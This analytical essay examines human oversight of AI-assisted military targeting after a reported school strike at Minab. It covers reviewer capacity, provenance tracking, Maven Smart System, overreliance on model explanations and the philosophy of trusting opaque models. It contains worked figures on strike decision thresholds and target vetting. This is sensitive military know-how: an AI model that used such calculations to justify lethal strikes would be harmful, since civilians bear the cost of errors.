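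Rosen and Anderson-Samways want human operators to review each AI-generated target carefully at every stage of the targeting cycle. At 1,000 targets a day, giving each target three full two-hour reviews would take 600 people. It would take far fewer if the later reviews covered only what had changed since the last one, though somebody would still have to identify those changes.

### Ways to close the gap

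An army could limit its nominations to the number its reviewers can check, which would be 100 a day with 20 reviewers and two-hour checks. This is the only response that needs no new staff, tools or preparation, but some real military targets would not be hit, perhaps including ones that would have been easiest to hit on the first day. Human Rights Watch, in *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), goes further and calls for an immediate moratorium on using AI as the basis for targeting decisions. A moratorium would end machine nominations but would not remove the old records that people had made.

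Peacetime vetting spreads the work over years. Suppose a database holds 5,000 fixed sites, 3% of them change use each year, and each analyst works 220 days a year. If every entry expires after a set time unless someone re-verifies it, and the checks catch every change, the costs and results are roughly:

| Entries expire after | Analysts needed all year | Outdated entries among 1,000 targets on the first day of a war |
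|---|---|---|
| One year | 5 | 15 |
| Three months | 18 | 4 |
| One month | 55 | 1 |

If the records were eleven years old, about 280 of the 1,000 would be outdated. Five analysts could therefore prevent most of these errors by re-verifying the records, which for buildings takes far less work than any other response.

Unlike a warning, an expiry date takes a target off the list automatically and keeps it off until someone renews it. Senior officers could still override the expiry, as they reportedly bypassed the warnings before Minab, but they would have to put each site back on the list. Renewal should require a new picture; otherwise, a reviewer could extend the date by looking at the old one.

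Grading checks by risk puts the time where a mistake would do most harm. Some of the Senate bills take this approach. Kirsten Gillibrand's would send uncertain or anomalous AI outputs for additional human review, and one from Chris Coons and Jack Reed would sort AI capabilities by how much human judgement they need. For 1,000 nominations, an army might divide the work like this:

| Group | Nominations | Time for each | Analyst-hours |
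|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment and sites far from homes, seen recently | 800 | 15 minutes | 200 |
| Sites near homes, or with records over a year old | 150 | 2 hours | 300 |
| Named people, and buildings where civilians may be | 50 | 6 hours | 300 |

The total is 800 hours, which takes 80 people instead of 200, and the hardest cases get three times as long as before. But someone must grade each nomination before anyone has checked it. If the grade came from the site's description in the database, the Minab school would have counted as a naval building and received a short check. Distance from homes and the age of the record are safer grounds for the grade, because they don't depend on the description being right.

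Random sampling can test whether the grading works. Suppose reviewers give 50 of the 800 low-risk nominations, chosen at random, a full two-hour check, which takes ten people. If 3% of the group are wrong, the reviewers have a 78% chance (1 − 0.97⁵⁰) of finding at least one error. Finding one should lead the commander to hold back the rest of the group. Even if they find none, up to about 6% of the group, or 48 targets, could still plausibly be wrong. Any particular mistaken site has only a one-in-sixteen chance of being in the sample, so sampling can measure the quality of the list but cannot replace individual checks on dangerous sites.

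Hiring more analysts is the most direct response but also the slowest, because they need training, clearances and access to compartments. Staff brought in during a crisis will also know less about the area than those who have followed it for years. Salaries are a minor obstacle, since two hours of checking at an assumed $100 an hour costs $200, a tiny fraction of the price of a cruise missile.

Software could take over the re-checking tasks it does quickly, such as comparing old and new images of every site on the list. The Decoder reports that AI is supposed to close the gaps that the Minab inquiry exposed. If the software flagged 5% of 1,000 sites as changed, ten people could give all 50 a full check in a day. How much this helps depends on how many changed sites the software fails to flag.

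### Whether deliberate targets leave years for checking

Defenders of the present system can argue, with some justification, that these daily totals exaggerate the problem because planners know about most fixed targets long in advance. A former senior defence official told The Washington Post that the United States had developed plans and targets for a war with Iran over decades. Each entry in the target database also has an agency responsible for keeping it current, so there was both time and a duty to check.

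Time to check targets helps only if someone spends it on the right sites, and The New York Times reported that Iran's navy had not been a top priority. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that staff also added hundreds of locations in the weeks before the attack, so those locations could not have had years of checking.

Some facts also go out of date too quickly to check in advance. Analysts can trace a report or search for a business months before a strike, but they need a recent image to know whether a family has moved in. If all 1,000 sites had been thoroughly checked in peacetime, analysts would only have to obtain a fresh image and assess civilian presence on the day of the strike. At 35 minutes a site, that would still take 58 people. Preparation would cut that day's work by about 70%, which is a strong reason to do it, but a team of ten would still be far too small.

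### Whether delay costs lives

Retired Lieutenant General Eric Wesley and Aaron Poynton, who runs a defence technology company, make the opposing case in Small Wars Journal's *Human Judgment at Machine Speed* (2026). They argue that rigidly requiring real-time human approval could lead to more civilian and American deaths. An exhausted operator with seconds to respond cannot review anything independently, they say, so approval may become a "ritual". They want commanders to exercise judgement earlier, for example by authorising a system to attack enemy armoured vehicles within a set area for one hour, with confidence thresholds and a way to abort.

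The cost of delay is real when the target is about to attack. Whether a check is worth the delay depends on five quantities: the chance p that the nomination is wrong, the chance s that the check reveals this, the number c of civilians a mistaken strike would kill, the chance q that the enemy attacks during the delay, and the number k of people that attack would kill. Ignoring other costs, the check saves lives on average if:

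p × s × c > q × k

Suppose a check would reveal 80% of errors but delay a strike on a suspected rocket truck by two hours, with a 10% chance that the truck fires in that time and kills five people. Waiting then leads to 0.5 deaths on average. If the truck is beside a house where six people live, and there is a 20% chance that it carries only pipes, the check saves 0.96 lives on average (0.20 × 0.80 × 6), so the commander should wait. If the truck is alone in the desert with a crew of three, and the chance of a mistake is 2%, the check saves about 0.05 lives on average, so the commander should strike.

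Wesley and Poynton reach a similar conclusion from a different argument, that human review should be strictest in populated areas and for attacks on people. Their proposal to approve a whole class of targets in advance suits armoured vehicles, which a sensor can recognise by shape, but it suits buildings much less well. A former naval building now used as a school may look the same from above except for a wall and some paint.

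They also compare a soldier, who could be considered ready for battle after identifying 80% of vehicles on flash cards, with experimental algorithms that scored about 98.8%. The machine is clearly better on this test, although it would still misidentify 12 vehicles in 1,000. But the score measures only vehicle recognition, and a higher score doesn't shorten the time a reviewer needs to check whether a record is still true or whose phone is at the garage.

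For a fixed site that poses no immediate threat, q is close to zero, and almost any check is worth the wait. A two-hour check delays an attack only if it starts less than two hours before the attack is due, so an army with enough reviewers could often finish it the day before. Part of the delay that Wesley and Poynton fear comes from having too few reviewers, which the Pentagon can fix without slowing strikes.

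## Keeping the evidence attached: provenance in targeting software

Tracing the intelligence reports took half an hour of the two-hour check on the garage. Software that stored a link from each statement to its source could cut that to a few minutes. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, published a format for such links, called PROV, in 2013. PROV can describe the history of a target nomination as easily as that of a web page, though its designers did not have targeting in mind.

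### The history of one nomination as a graph

*PROV Model Primer* (Gil and Miles, 2013) explains the three basic parts of PROV with the example of a chart in a newspaper. An entity is a thing with a history, such as a recording or a database record. An activity, such as a translation, uses entities and produces new ones. An agent is a person, organisation or program with some responsibility for an activity. Together they form a graph whose arrows lead from each entity back to whatever it came from.

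If the targeteer nominated the garage on 12 March, the branch of the graph that leads back to the phone call might look like this:

| Entity | Activity that produced it | Agent | Made from | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recording | Interception | Listening post | The call itself | 3 March |
| Transcript | Transcription | Speech software, version 2.1 | Recording | 3 March |
| English text | Translation | Translation model, version 5 | Transcript | 4 March |
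| Summary, version 1: "long pipes" | Summarising | Signals analyst | English text | 5 March |
| Summary, version 2: "rockets" | Editing | Signals analyst | Summary, version 1 | 6 March |
| Score of 0.87 | Scoring | Site model, version 3 | Summary (version 2), image report, handset records, depot record | 11 March |
| Nomination, version 1 | Drafting | Targeteer | The score and its four inputs | 12 March |

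A commander who doubts the word "rockets" can trace it from the bottom of the record upwards. The word is in version 2 of the summary but not in version 1, so it was added on 6 March, and the signals analyst is the person to call. PROV treats every revision as a new entity, so the graph can hold both versions. If the analyst later restores "long pipes" in a version 3, the software can find every nomination that used version 2, including those by other staff.

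The full standard, Moreau and Missier's *PROV-DM* (2013), has other features that would suit targeting:

- An activity can invalidate an entity at a set time. If the depot record expired on 1 January, the software could detect that the model used it in March.
- Two agencies can link their separate descriptions of the same thing. This could expose two reports that come from one informant.
- Links need only identifiers. The graph can therefore include a recording from a restricted compartment without its content, although the identifier still reveals that a recording exists.
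- A provenance record can have its own author and date. An investigator could then tell whether someone wrote the trail before the strike or reconstructed it afterwards.

But PROV makes most details optional. A record with no dates can comply with the standard, so an army would have to make the important fields compulsory. The graph also doesn't show whether an input affected the result. Moreau and Missier give the example of a painter who mixes a colour and never puts it on the canvas. The garage graph likewise shows that the model received the depot record, but not whether the record affected the score.

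### Evidence for and against each claim

Evidence decomposition splits a nomination into separate claims and lists what supports and what contradicts each of them. For the garage, the list might be:

| Claim | Support | Contrary evidence and gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Army trucks use the garage | Fourteen images, "possibly military" | No military markings visible |
| The caller meant rockets | "Long pipes" in a translated call | Garages also fit exhaust pipes |
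| An enemy officer visits | His handset was nearby on four nights | It was elsewhere on six, and the bakery is within the error |
| The site is still military | A depot record | The record is eleven years old, and the site now repairs cars |
| Nobody sleeps there | Two drone passes | The crew could not see under the roof or into the caravan |

The last column is the easiest to neglect, because staff who are looking for targets mostly collect reasons to nominate them. Suppose the other evidence puts the odds that the garage is hiding rockets at 10 to 1, a probability of 91%, and someone then finds the garage's website, which advertises exhaust fitting. If 90% of ordinary garages have such a website but only 30% of those hiding rockets do, the website has a likelihood ratio of one third, which lowers the probability to 77%.

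An empty cell in that column could mean that analysts searched for contrary evidence and found none, or that nobody searched. Software could distinguish the two cases by recording each search as an activity, with a date and a name.

### Recomputing the score without one source

Suppose the army replaces its learned model with a simpler one that multiplies likelihood ratios. One garage in 100 holds rockets, and the ratios are 15 for the call, 11 for the trucks and 6 for the handset.

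all three sources: odds = (1/99) × 15 × 11 × 6 = 10, so the score is 10 ÷ 11 ≈ 0.91

without the call: odds = (1/99) × 11 × 6 ≈ 0.67, so the score is 0.67 ÷ 1.67 ≈ 0.40

Removing the trucks instead would give 0.48, and removing the handset 0.63. As in the points system, the call matters most. If the call turned out to be worthless, the garage would more likely than not be an ordinary one.

The fall to 0.40 does not show that the call is wrong or even weak. A clear photograph of rockets inside the garage would cause a larger fall, even though it would be excellent evidence.

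Overlap between sources can make the test misleading. Suppose an ally's report also mentions rockets, but only because the ally read a summary of the same call. Or suppose there is no such report, but the imagery analyst found the trucks much more suspicious (a ratio of 11 instead of 2) because they had already heard about the "long pipes".

| Situation | Full score | Without the call | Without everything the call influenced |
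|---|---|---|---|
| The three sources are independent | 0.91 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| An ally repeats the call, and the software counts it once | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.40 |
| An ally repeats the call, and the software counts it twice | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.40 |
| The imagery analyst had heard about the call | 0.91 | 0.40 | 0.11 |

When the software correctly counts the repeated call once, removing either the call or the ally's report leaves the score unchanged, because the other takes its place. Each looks dispensable, and the stable score would reassure the commander, even though the nomination depends on a single recording.

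Software should therefore remove everything that comes from the same origin, not just one feed. A PROV graph makes this possible if the ally has recorded where its report came from. The graph will not show a link created by an unrecorded conversation between two analysts.

### What is known about Maven

Little public information exists on how far Maven Smart System keeps such links. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, published by the Washington research institute CSIS, gives the most detailed account. It cites the journalist Katrina Manson's finding that Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024, and industry sources who said the number had since grown significantly. It also lists six baseline capabilities from unpublished Palantir documents, including target management, object detection and help with sharing intelligence with allies. Provenance is not among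 the six, but the list is incomplete, so Maven may well store more history than the list suggests.

According to CSIS, Maven users can switch between sensor types and confirm or reject the AI's object labels. CSIS concludes that Maven can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor", but it bases that conclusion on what the interface lets people do. There are no public figures on how often users reject a label or open the original source.

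The evidence that the software saves time is somewhat better, although much of it comes from people who built or bought the system. Drew Cukor, the founding director of Project Maven, said that analysts used to spend 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. If that is even roughly right, a shared display could free many hours for checking, though staff may not use them that way. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, found no evidence that Maven had made targeting more accurate. The Pentagon publishes so little that an improvement could have gone unmeasured, but Maven's advocates have not demonstrated one.

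Maven Smart System reportedly had more than 20,000 users in May 2025, according to CSIS. A Pentagon official put the number above 100,000 in September 2026 (Harper 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*).

Marta Bo, a legal researcher at the Asser Institute in the Netherlands, described more safeguards than the list from Palantir's documents. In *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran* (Bo, 2026), she wrote that planners can choose which datasets such systems use, and that the systems have functions to flag the age of data and prompt further verification. She argued that if planners had fed the system outdated data, failing to configure it properly would itself breach the duty to take feasible precautions. It is not publicly known whether Maven had these functions switched on before the strike.

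### The changes to Maven after Minab

On 22 September 2026, The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, a news summary that draws on Bloomberg's reporting, described how Central Command had tightened its procedures after the school strike. Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir had together made dozens of changes to the system. The account is second-hand and short on technical detail, but it describes these changes:

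- Maven can reassess the intelligence behind a target.
- It can flag anomalies and inconsistencies.
- It can help analysts work out whether a building has a military or a civilian use.
- The military has added more open-source intelligence, to give analysts a clearer picture of civilian activity near a target.
- Staff follow stricter procedures for reviewing and refreshing planned targets before anyone authorises a strike.

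Pentagon officials said Maven does not select or remove targets on its own. It also cannot correct outdated entries in the authoritative databases by itself. Some defence officials and outside experts still worried that old or wrong intelligence could lead to deadly mistakes, The Yeshiva World reported.

These changes address the right problem. The school had a website, and a program that compared the location given there with the target list might have found a school where the database listed a naval facility. Checking for such contradictions takes little computing and could be done for every fixed target on the list.

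The inability to correct the database is serious because an error that staff catch once can still mislead others later. Suppose Maven flags a building, an analyst confirms that it is a school, and the staff drop it from that day's list. The database still describes it as a naval facility, so a planner who uses another system next month will find the same false description, as the target staff did before Minab.

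Letting software rewrite the database would be risky, because a faulty program could corrupt thousands of entries overnight, and an enemy could protect a missile store by setting up a website for a fake school. It would be safer for Maven to file a change request automatically and hold the target until someone with authority over the record had accepted or rejected the request. The published account does not mention such a procedure.

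Adding open-source data also brings in material of uneven quality. Palmieri and colleagues found that research on AI for open-source intelligence has focused much more on collection and analysis than on verification and decision support. Researchers had also tested the most autonomous systems only under benign conditions, with nobody trying to deceive them, so the results are a poor guide to how the systems would perform in a war.

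### Whether people catch more errors when they can see the evidence

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), at Australia's national science agency CSIRO, compared three ways of showing people the evidence behind an AI's answers. They recruited 162 members of the American public and divided them into three groups of 54. Each person judged 15 answers about three science news articles on threatened animals. The answers covered points such as where a study took place or what it found. The researchers had inserted plausible errors into an average of 30% of the answers.

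One group could open the full article. Another saw the three paragraphs that a keyword search ranked most relevant. The last group saw an explanation written by a language model. The researchers told this group that a different AI would check the answer and explain whether it was correct, but they had asked the model to justify the answer, although it sometimes pointed out an error.

| Result | Full article | Retrieved paragraphs | Model's explanation |
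|---|---|---|---|
| Time per correct judgement | 46 seconds | 33 seconds | 25 seconds |
| Judgements that were right | 86% | 83% | 81% |
| Answers accepted | 72% | 65% | 87% |
| Trust in the AI's answers, out of 7 | 4.1 | 4.3 | 5.4 |
| Wrong answers caught (calculated) | 74% | 81% | 40% |
| Correct answers accepted (calculated) | 91% | 84% | 98% |

The last two rows follow from the accuracy and acceptance rates if exactly 30% of the answers were wrong. The groups' overall accuracy did not differ significantly, but they made different mistakes. People who read the model's explanations accepted almost every answer, which was the right decision for the 70% that were correct, but they missed most of the errors. They were just as confident in their judgements as the other groups.

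If these rates applied to 1,000 nominations of which 30 were wrong, reviewers would catch about 22 errors and reject about 90 sound nominations with the full source, 24 and 150 with retrieved passages, and 12 and 20 with a model's explanation. Reviewers using retrieved passages would catch the most errors, but they would also send many sound nominations back for another look. That seems acceptable for fixed targets that pose no immediate threat.

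Military analysts may do better than the participants, who had no training and little at stake. They might also do worse, since a target folder is longer than a news article and they may expect fewer than 30% of nominations to be wrong. A nomination such as "Active rocket store used by enemy supply unit" is a summary, and for summaries and lists, participants with the model's explanations were significantly less accurate than those with the full article. For simple facts, the kind of evidence made no difference to accuracy.

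The experiment tested only one-sided explanations. Irons and colleagues suggest that a model that gave arguments both for and against an answer might cause less overreliance, and earlier studies of fact-checking support this.

### Explanations that a person can verify

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer. In the paper's example, an AI reports that there is a way through a maze, and a person must either trust it or solve the maze. If the AI also draws the path, the person can trace it to see whether it crosses a wall.

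Most explanations in published experiments instead show which inputs influenced the AI most, for example by highlighting words in a review the AI judged to be fake. This describes how the AI reached its answer but doesn't help anyone check whether the answer is right. If the highlighted words seem sensible, people may trust the AI more, even when it is wrong.

Fok and Weld compared 29 results from earlier studies, looking for cases in which a person with an AI did better than either alone. All five results in which the explanation allowed people to verify the AI's answer showed this benefit. Of the 24 in which it didn't, three appeared to show a benefit, but the AI's answer and confidence score had produced the same benefit without an explanation. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld themselves decided which explanations allowed verification, and five results are not many.

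In the garage case, a recording of the sentence about the pipes, with its transcript, would let someone who speaks the dialect check the translation in a minute, though it would not establish what the pipes were. A chart showing that the handset contributed 0.385 to the score would not help the commander verify anything.

A claim can also be easy to verify even when its opposite is hard to verify. One recent image of children in a playground is enough to show that children use a site, but no image can show as quickly that a site is empty. The claim "no civilians present" is therefore among the hardest to support with displayed evidence.

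### How a complete record can still fail

The first problem is that people may not open the evidence. Irons and colleagues discarded responses from participants who had not looked at the supporting material, so their results cover only those who had. Suppose half of approvers read the retrieved passages and catch 81% of errors, while the other half approve everything. Together they catch about 40%, no better than the group with the model's explanations. With 179 or more data sources, the graph for one nomination could have hundreds of entries, and few approvers would read it all. The software could instead group sources that share an origin, then open the source whose removal would lower the score most.

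Staff may also see a warning and proceed anyway, as senior officers reportedly did before Minab. Frequent false alarms make this more likely. Suppose 30 of 1,000 targets are outdated, and Maven flags 80% of those and 10% of the others. It produces 24 correct flags and 97 false ones. A reviewer who checks five flags at random has about a one-in-three chance of finding that all five are false, and may then stop checking flags.

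The wording of the flag could affect how easily a reviewer can check it. "Record may be out of date" leaves the reviewer to research the problem. Fok and Weld recommend the kind of explanation a reviewer can check in a minute or two, such as "The database lists a naval facility here, but a school gives this address on its website."

The hardest failure to notice is an accurate provenance trail that leads to a false record. In the CSIRO experiment, an answer was correct if it matched the article. By that standard, a reviewer who compared the Minab target with its database entry should have approved it, because the entry did describe a naval facility. A graph could have accurately shown who wrote the entry, when, and which coordinates came from it. Bo suggests that tamper-resistant logs, including blockchain-based ones, could help investigators trace decisions. They would, but they would also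 preserve any false entries.

The date of the last observation was the only thing in that graph that would have given the reviewer a reason for doubt. The reviewer could have used the graph to find the 2019 finding that contradicted the entry only if somebody had already linked that finding to the entry.

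## Deciding when reliance without checking is justified

Even with a complete provenance graph, the commander takes most of the garage nomination on trust. The commander cannot translate the call, and nobody can follow the calculation behind the 0.87. Philosophers call this epistemic dependence, which means believing something on another's word without having the evidence for it or being able to assess that evidence. Their arguments about when such dependence is rational come mainly from work on human experts and computer simulations, so some fit a target nomination better than others.

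### Believing without the evidence

In *Epistemic Dependence*, the philosopher John Hardwig (1985) argued that people can rationally believe things for which they have no evidence. Suppose the signals analyst has good evidence that the caller meant rockets. The commander can rationally believe it too, if the commander has good reasons to think that the analyst has good reasons. This holds even if the commander could not do the analyst's work or understand the analyst's explanation. Otherwise, Hardwig argued, people's beliefs would become less rational as their society learned more, because each person could check a smaller share of what was known.

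His main example was a physics paper with 99 authors. The team spent about 50 person-years on equipment and perhaps another 50 on collecting data, then measured 300,000 interesting events to find 47 of the kind it wanted. Nobody could have done this alone, and many of the authors would not have known how the team arrived at a given number in the paper.

Hardwig also thought it was sometimes irrational to think for oneself. A commander who overruled the translator with the help of a phrase book would usually make things worse. A layperson can raise objections but should let the expert decide whether they are good ones, with some exceptions. A layperson may refuse to defer to an expert who has an interest in the outcome, is protecting colleagues or is giving in to pressure. These exceptions could cover many cases in targeting. When leaders press analysts to supply targets, as Pentagon leaders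 reportedly did before the Iran war, an approver has a reason to ask for more than the analysts' word.

Trust of this kind adds nothing to the evidence. In Hardwig's view, the case for rockets is no stronger after the commander learns that the analyst has a recording. The chain of trust must also end with somebody who has the evidence. At Minab, it ended with the old database entry, and apparently nobody in the chain had current evidence about the building.

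The 0.87 traces back to a model. Its developers may know how often it is right, but they have never studied the garage. The commander can therefore rely on them to say how reliable the model is, but not whether the garage contains rockets.

### Goldman's five tests

In *Experts*, Alvin Goldman (2001) thought such trust need not be as blind as Hardwig had made it seem. He asked how a novice could choose between two experts who disagree, and listed five kinds of evidence the novice could use. The table applies them to the model and to the signals analyst.

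| Goldman's test | The model's score of 0.87 | The analyst's claim about rockets |
|---|---|---|
| Arguments from both experts | Fails, because there is no visible argument and no rival expert | Half met, since the analyst can give reasons but nobody argues for exhaust pipes |
| Agreement from other experts | Fails if the other models learned from the same labels | Met if another linguist reached the same reading separately |
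| Appraisal by people who know the field | Met if a test office has approved the model for this kind of site | Met by qualifications and supervisors' ratings |
| Interests and biases | Can be checked by asking who built and tested the model | Can be checked by asking who wanted the target |
| Track record | Fails unless someone has established the truth about earlier sites | Often fails for the same reason |

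The first test requires experts to debate each other. A novice who cannot judge their premises may still notice that one of them answers every objection and the other does not. Goldman treated this as a fair but inconclusive sign of expertise, and warned that a polished speaker can give the same impression without being an expert. A nomination normally reaches the commander without anyone arguing that the garage has no military use.

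For the second test, Goldman proved that agreement can be worthless even when the second expert does not simply copy the first. Suppose a second model agrees with the first model's nominations 80% of the time, whether or not the site holds rockets. Its agreement has a likelihood ratio of 0.80 ÷ 0.80 = 1, so it adds no evidence that the site holds rockets. Goldman called such a source a "non-discriminating reflector". For its agreement to count as evidence, the second model must be more likely to agree when the first is right than when it is wrong.

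The fourth test is often the easiest for an outsider to apply. Goldman cited a study of research on new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of studies sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. A commander who learns that only the supplier has tested the targeting model should be similarly wary of a good result.

Goldman thought a track record might be a novice's best evidence. Few people can predict when an eclipse will occur over a particular town, but anyone there on the day can see whether an astronomer's prediction was right. After enough correct predictions, a novice can trust the astronomer without learning astronomy. The results of a strike are rarely so clear. In Kabul, the team misread even the fireball. If an army never visits the places it bombs, its approvers may never find out whether the model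 was right.

### When nobody can follow the steps

Hardwig's physicists could divide the work so that somebody understood each part. Paul Humphreys (2008) argued in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* that computing had created a different problem. He called a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all the steps that matter to whether its result is justified, and essentially opaque if the person could never know them all, given human limits.

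The translated call is opaque only to people who don't speak the dialect, such as the commander, while the 0.87 is essentially opaque to everyone. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, distinguish between lacking access to the steps behind a result and having access but being unable to check them all. Printing out every number in the site model would give the commander access, but checking them all would take longer than a lifetime.

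Durán and Formanek do not conclude that people should reject such results. They start from reliabilism, a family of theories that tie the justification of a belief to the reliability of the process that produced it (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Reliabilist Epistemology*, 2008). They borrow an example from Goldman, who helped to develop the theory. A good cup from a bad espresso machine is luck, but when a reliable machine makes a good cup, the next one will probably be good too, whether or not the drinker understands the machine.

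Their version, computational reliabilism, applies this to computers. A person is justified in believing a result if it comes from a reliable computation. They give four sources of evidence for reliability:

- **Verification and validation:** engineers check that the program does what its designers intended, and that its results match observations.
- **Robustness:** several different models give the same result.
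- **History:** the methods behind the program have worked before, and its builders have learned from those that failed.
- **Expert knowledge:** specialists find the assumptions and the results plausible.

In the simplest form of reliabilism, it is enough that the process is reliable, even if nobody knows it. Durán and Formanek also require that someone who relies on a testing method be able to give reasons for trusting it. They admit they cannot say where this chain of reasons ends.

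Commanders already rely on radar sets and medicines they could not explain, which is a good reason not to require that they understand a model before using it. Their reliance then has to be justified by evidence that the model is reliable, and that evidence is hard to get for targeting models. *Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) adds debate, experiment and replication by a wider community to the evidence that can support an algorithm. Secrecy prevents most of this for a military model, since outsiders cannot repeat a test on data they are not allowed to see.

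### Right 95% of the time, but not here

Suppose an army has established the truth about 1,000 of the site model's past nominations, and 950 were correct. The commander reads "95% reliable" and is inclined to approve the garage. But 900 of those nominations were isolated military sites and only 100 were in towns:

isolated sites: 880 right out of 900, or 98%

sites in towns: 70 right out of 100, or 70%

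all sites: (880 + 70) ÷ 1,000 = 95%

The overall figure is correct, but it is based mostly on places unlike the garage. A commander who relied on it to approve 100 sites in towns would expect five mistakes and get about 30.

The choice of 70% raises a further difficulty, which philosophers call the reference class problem. The garage belongs to many classes at once, and the model may have a different record in each:

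| Class that includes the garage | Right in the test | Share right | Plausible range for the true rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All nominations | 950 of 1,000 | 95% | 93–96% |
| Sites in towns | 70 of 100 | 70% | 60–78% |
| Garages in towns | 6 of 10 | 60% | 31–83% |
| Garages in towns with an old depot record | 2 of 2 | 100% | 34–100% |

Narrower classes resemble the garage more closely but contain fewer cases, and no formula determines which row to use. A sensible commander would use the 70% figure, because its class has enough cases to be informative and differs from the overall record for an understandable reason, which is that towns contain many civilian buildings with trucks outside. The commander should also treat the ten garages as a hint that the true figure may be lower, and give almost no weight to the perfect score in the last row.

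Even an algorithm whose outputs are true 70% of the time would satisfy a loose form of reliabilism, since Durán defines a reliable algorithm as one that produces true outputs "most of the time". The definition doesn't specify how reliable an algorithm must be to justify a strike.

Durán himself warns against treating accuracy as sufficient. His example is a neural network that two computer scientists trained in 2016 on more than 1,850 identity photographs to separate criminals from other people. It scored 0.954 on a measure of how well it ranked one group above the other, where 0.5 would be chance. Durán argues that nobody could justifiably believe a person is a criminal on this basis, because criminality depends on laws and social circumstances that a face does not show. A targeting model that labels someone a "member" of an armed group from phone use is open to the same objection. Its score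 may reflect a real pattern in the data that is not what makes someone a lawful target.

### A different place and an enemy who adapts

A system that has been reliable in one place may not be reliable in another. Durán gives the example of IBM's Watson for Oncology, a program that recommended cancer treatments. It had been successful in the United States, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its results matched or came close to local doctors' best judgement.

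*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) gives three standard statistical conditions for applying a test score to new cases: the test data must be independent of the model, the test cases must be independent draws from the same population as the new ones, and there must be enough of them. The second is the hardest to meet in war. According to *Robustness quantification* (2025), differences between a classifier's training data and the data it is later used on are very common and can greatly affect its performance, but people often tacitly assume that the two are the same.

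An enemy can create such a difference on purpose. Suppose the enemy notices that garages with covered trucks keep getting bombed. It moves the rockets from half of the 70 town sites where the model was right into bakeries and leaves the trucks where they are. The model still nominates the same 100 sites, but only 35 of them now hold rockets. The software is unchanged, and last month's test result is still 70%. The espresso machine and the eclipse are poor guides here because neither involves an opponent.

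Retraining the model on newer sites could help, but the result would be a different model with a shorter record. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) examines this tension between changing data and changing models. It also considers what to do when a human and a system disagree. Computational reliabilism suggests deferring to whichever is more reliable, but the paper concludes that this does not yet settle the matter, partly because most specialists do not go so far as to call machine-learning systems superior to human experts. In the garage case, the army cannot apply the rule unless it knows how often both the model and its own analysts are right about sites in towns.

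### What the approver must know

A model could be reliable for garages in towns even if the commander had no reason to think so. Approval would then be a guess for the commander, even if the strike hit rockets. Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, argue that if computational reliabilism is to guide action, the person acting needs their own justification for judging the system reliable, which typically requires institutions that divide up the work of assessing it.

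A test office could examine the model and tell the commander, "In our latest test, in March, it was right about 70 of 100 sites in towns." The commander would not have the test data but would have good reasons to think that the office did. This is the ordinary dependence on experts that Hardwig describes, provided that the office is independent of the supplier and of whoever wants the strike.

According to *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026), reliability gives people defeasible reasons to use a system's outputs in action and further deliberation. Other evidence, such as the garage's website advertising exhaust fitting, can defeat those reasons. The paper also treats evidence that people and AI do better together than either does alone as one sign that the team's results are reliable. An army could therefore test the model and the approvers as a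 team, which would show whether the approvers were catching any of the model's errors.

Defeasible reasons for trusting a nomination protect nobody if the approver cannot find or act on the evidence that would defeat them. Dorsey and Bo, using reported Israeli practice as a case study, argue that decision-support systems increasingly help identify, select and nominate targets, and can constrain or even exclude meaningful human involvement. Nadibaidze and colleagues are wary of the word "support" because it implies that the software strengthens human judgement, when it sometimes appears to weaken it. Hardwig describes a layperson who decides to defer to an expert, whereas an officer who clears a queue at 20 seconds a target may defer without deciding to.

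### Whether a human analyst deserves more trust

An experienced imagery analyst may recognise a military truck without being able to say how, and nobody can inspect the steps in the analyst's brain. Rejecting the model only because nobody can inspect its steps would therefore be a double standard.

The practical difference is that the commander can question the analyst. Suppose an analyst is right about 60 of every 100 sites in towns, which is worse than the model's 70. Under questioning, the analyst withdraws 60% of the wrong claims and 10% of the right ones. That leaves 54 right claims and 16 wrong ones:

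share right after questioning = 54 ÷ (54 + 16) ≈ 77%

The analyst, though less accurate, has become the better source, but only if they admit doubt, which people under pressure may not do. A language model can also answer questions about a nomination, but in the CSIRO experiment people who read a model's one-sided explanations missed most of the errors.

The commander can also hold the analyst responsible. An analyst who expects to answer for a mistake has a reason to mention the "long pipes", though this doesn't guarantee that any single judgement is true. Analysts can lie or protect their careers, and a scoring model has no motive to do either. But one analyst's misreading usually affects a few sites, while a model that misclassifies tyre warehouses as rocket stores will make the same mistake across the whole country on the same day.

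### Whether killing requires more evidence

Most people would drive to a garage on a 70% chance that it is open, but would want to be more than 70% sure that it held weapons before bombing it. Philosophers disagree about why. On the traditional view, the evidence supports the same degree of belief in both cases, and the stakes affect only what one should do. Moral encroachment is the view that the moral stakes also help determine whether the belief is justified. On this view, evidence that would justify believing that a garage contains pipes when planning a delivery might not justify believing that it contains rockets when planning a strike.

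The traditional view can go a long way with simple arithmetic. Suppose a correct strike on the garage would save two lives on average and a mistaken one would kill six civilians. If p is the probability that the nomination is right, the strike saves lives on balance only if:

2 × p > 6 × (1 − p), so p > 75%

Many people think it is worse to kill someone by mistake than to fail to prevent a death. If each mistaken killing counts three times as much, the threshold rises to 90%. The commander who believes the 95% figure would strike under either threshold, and the commander who uses 70% would strike under neither.

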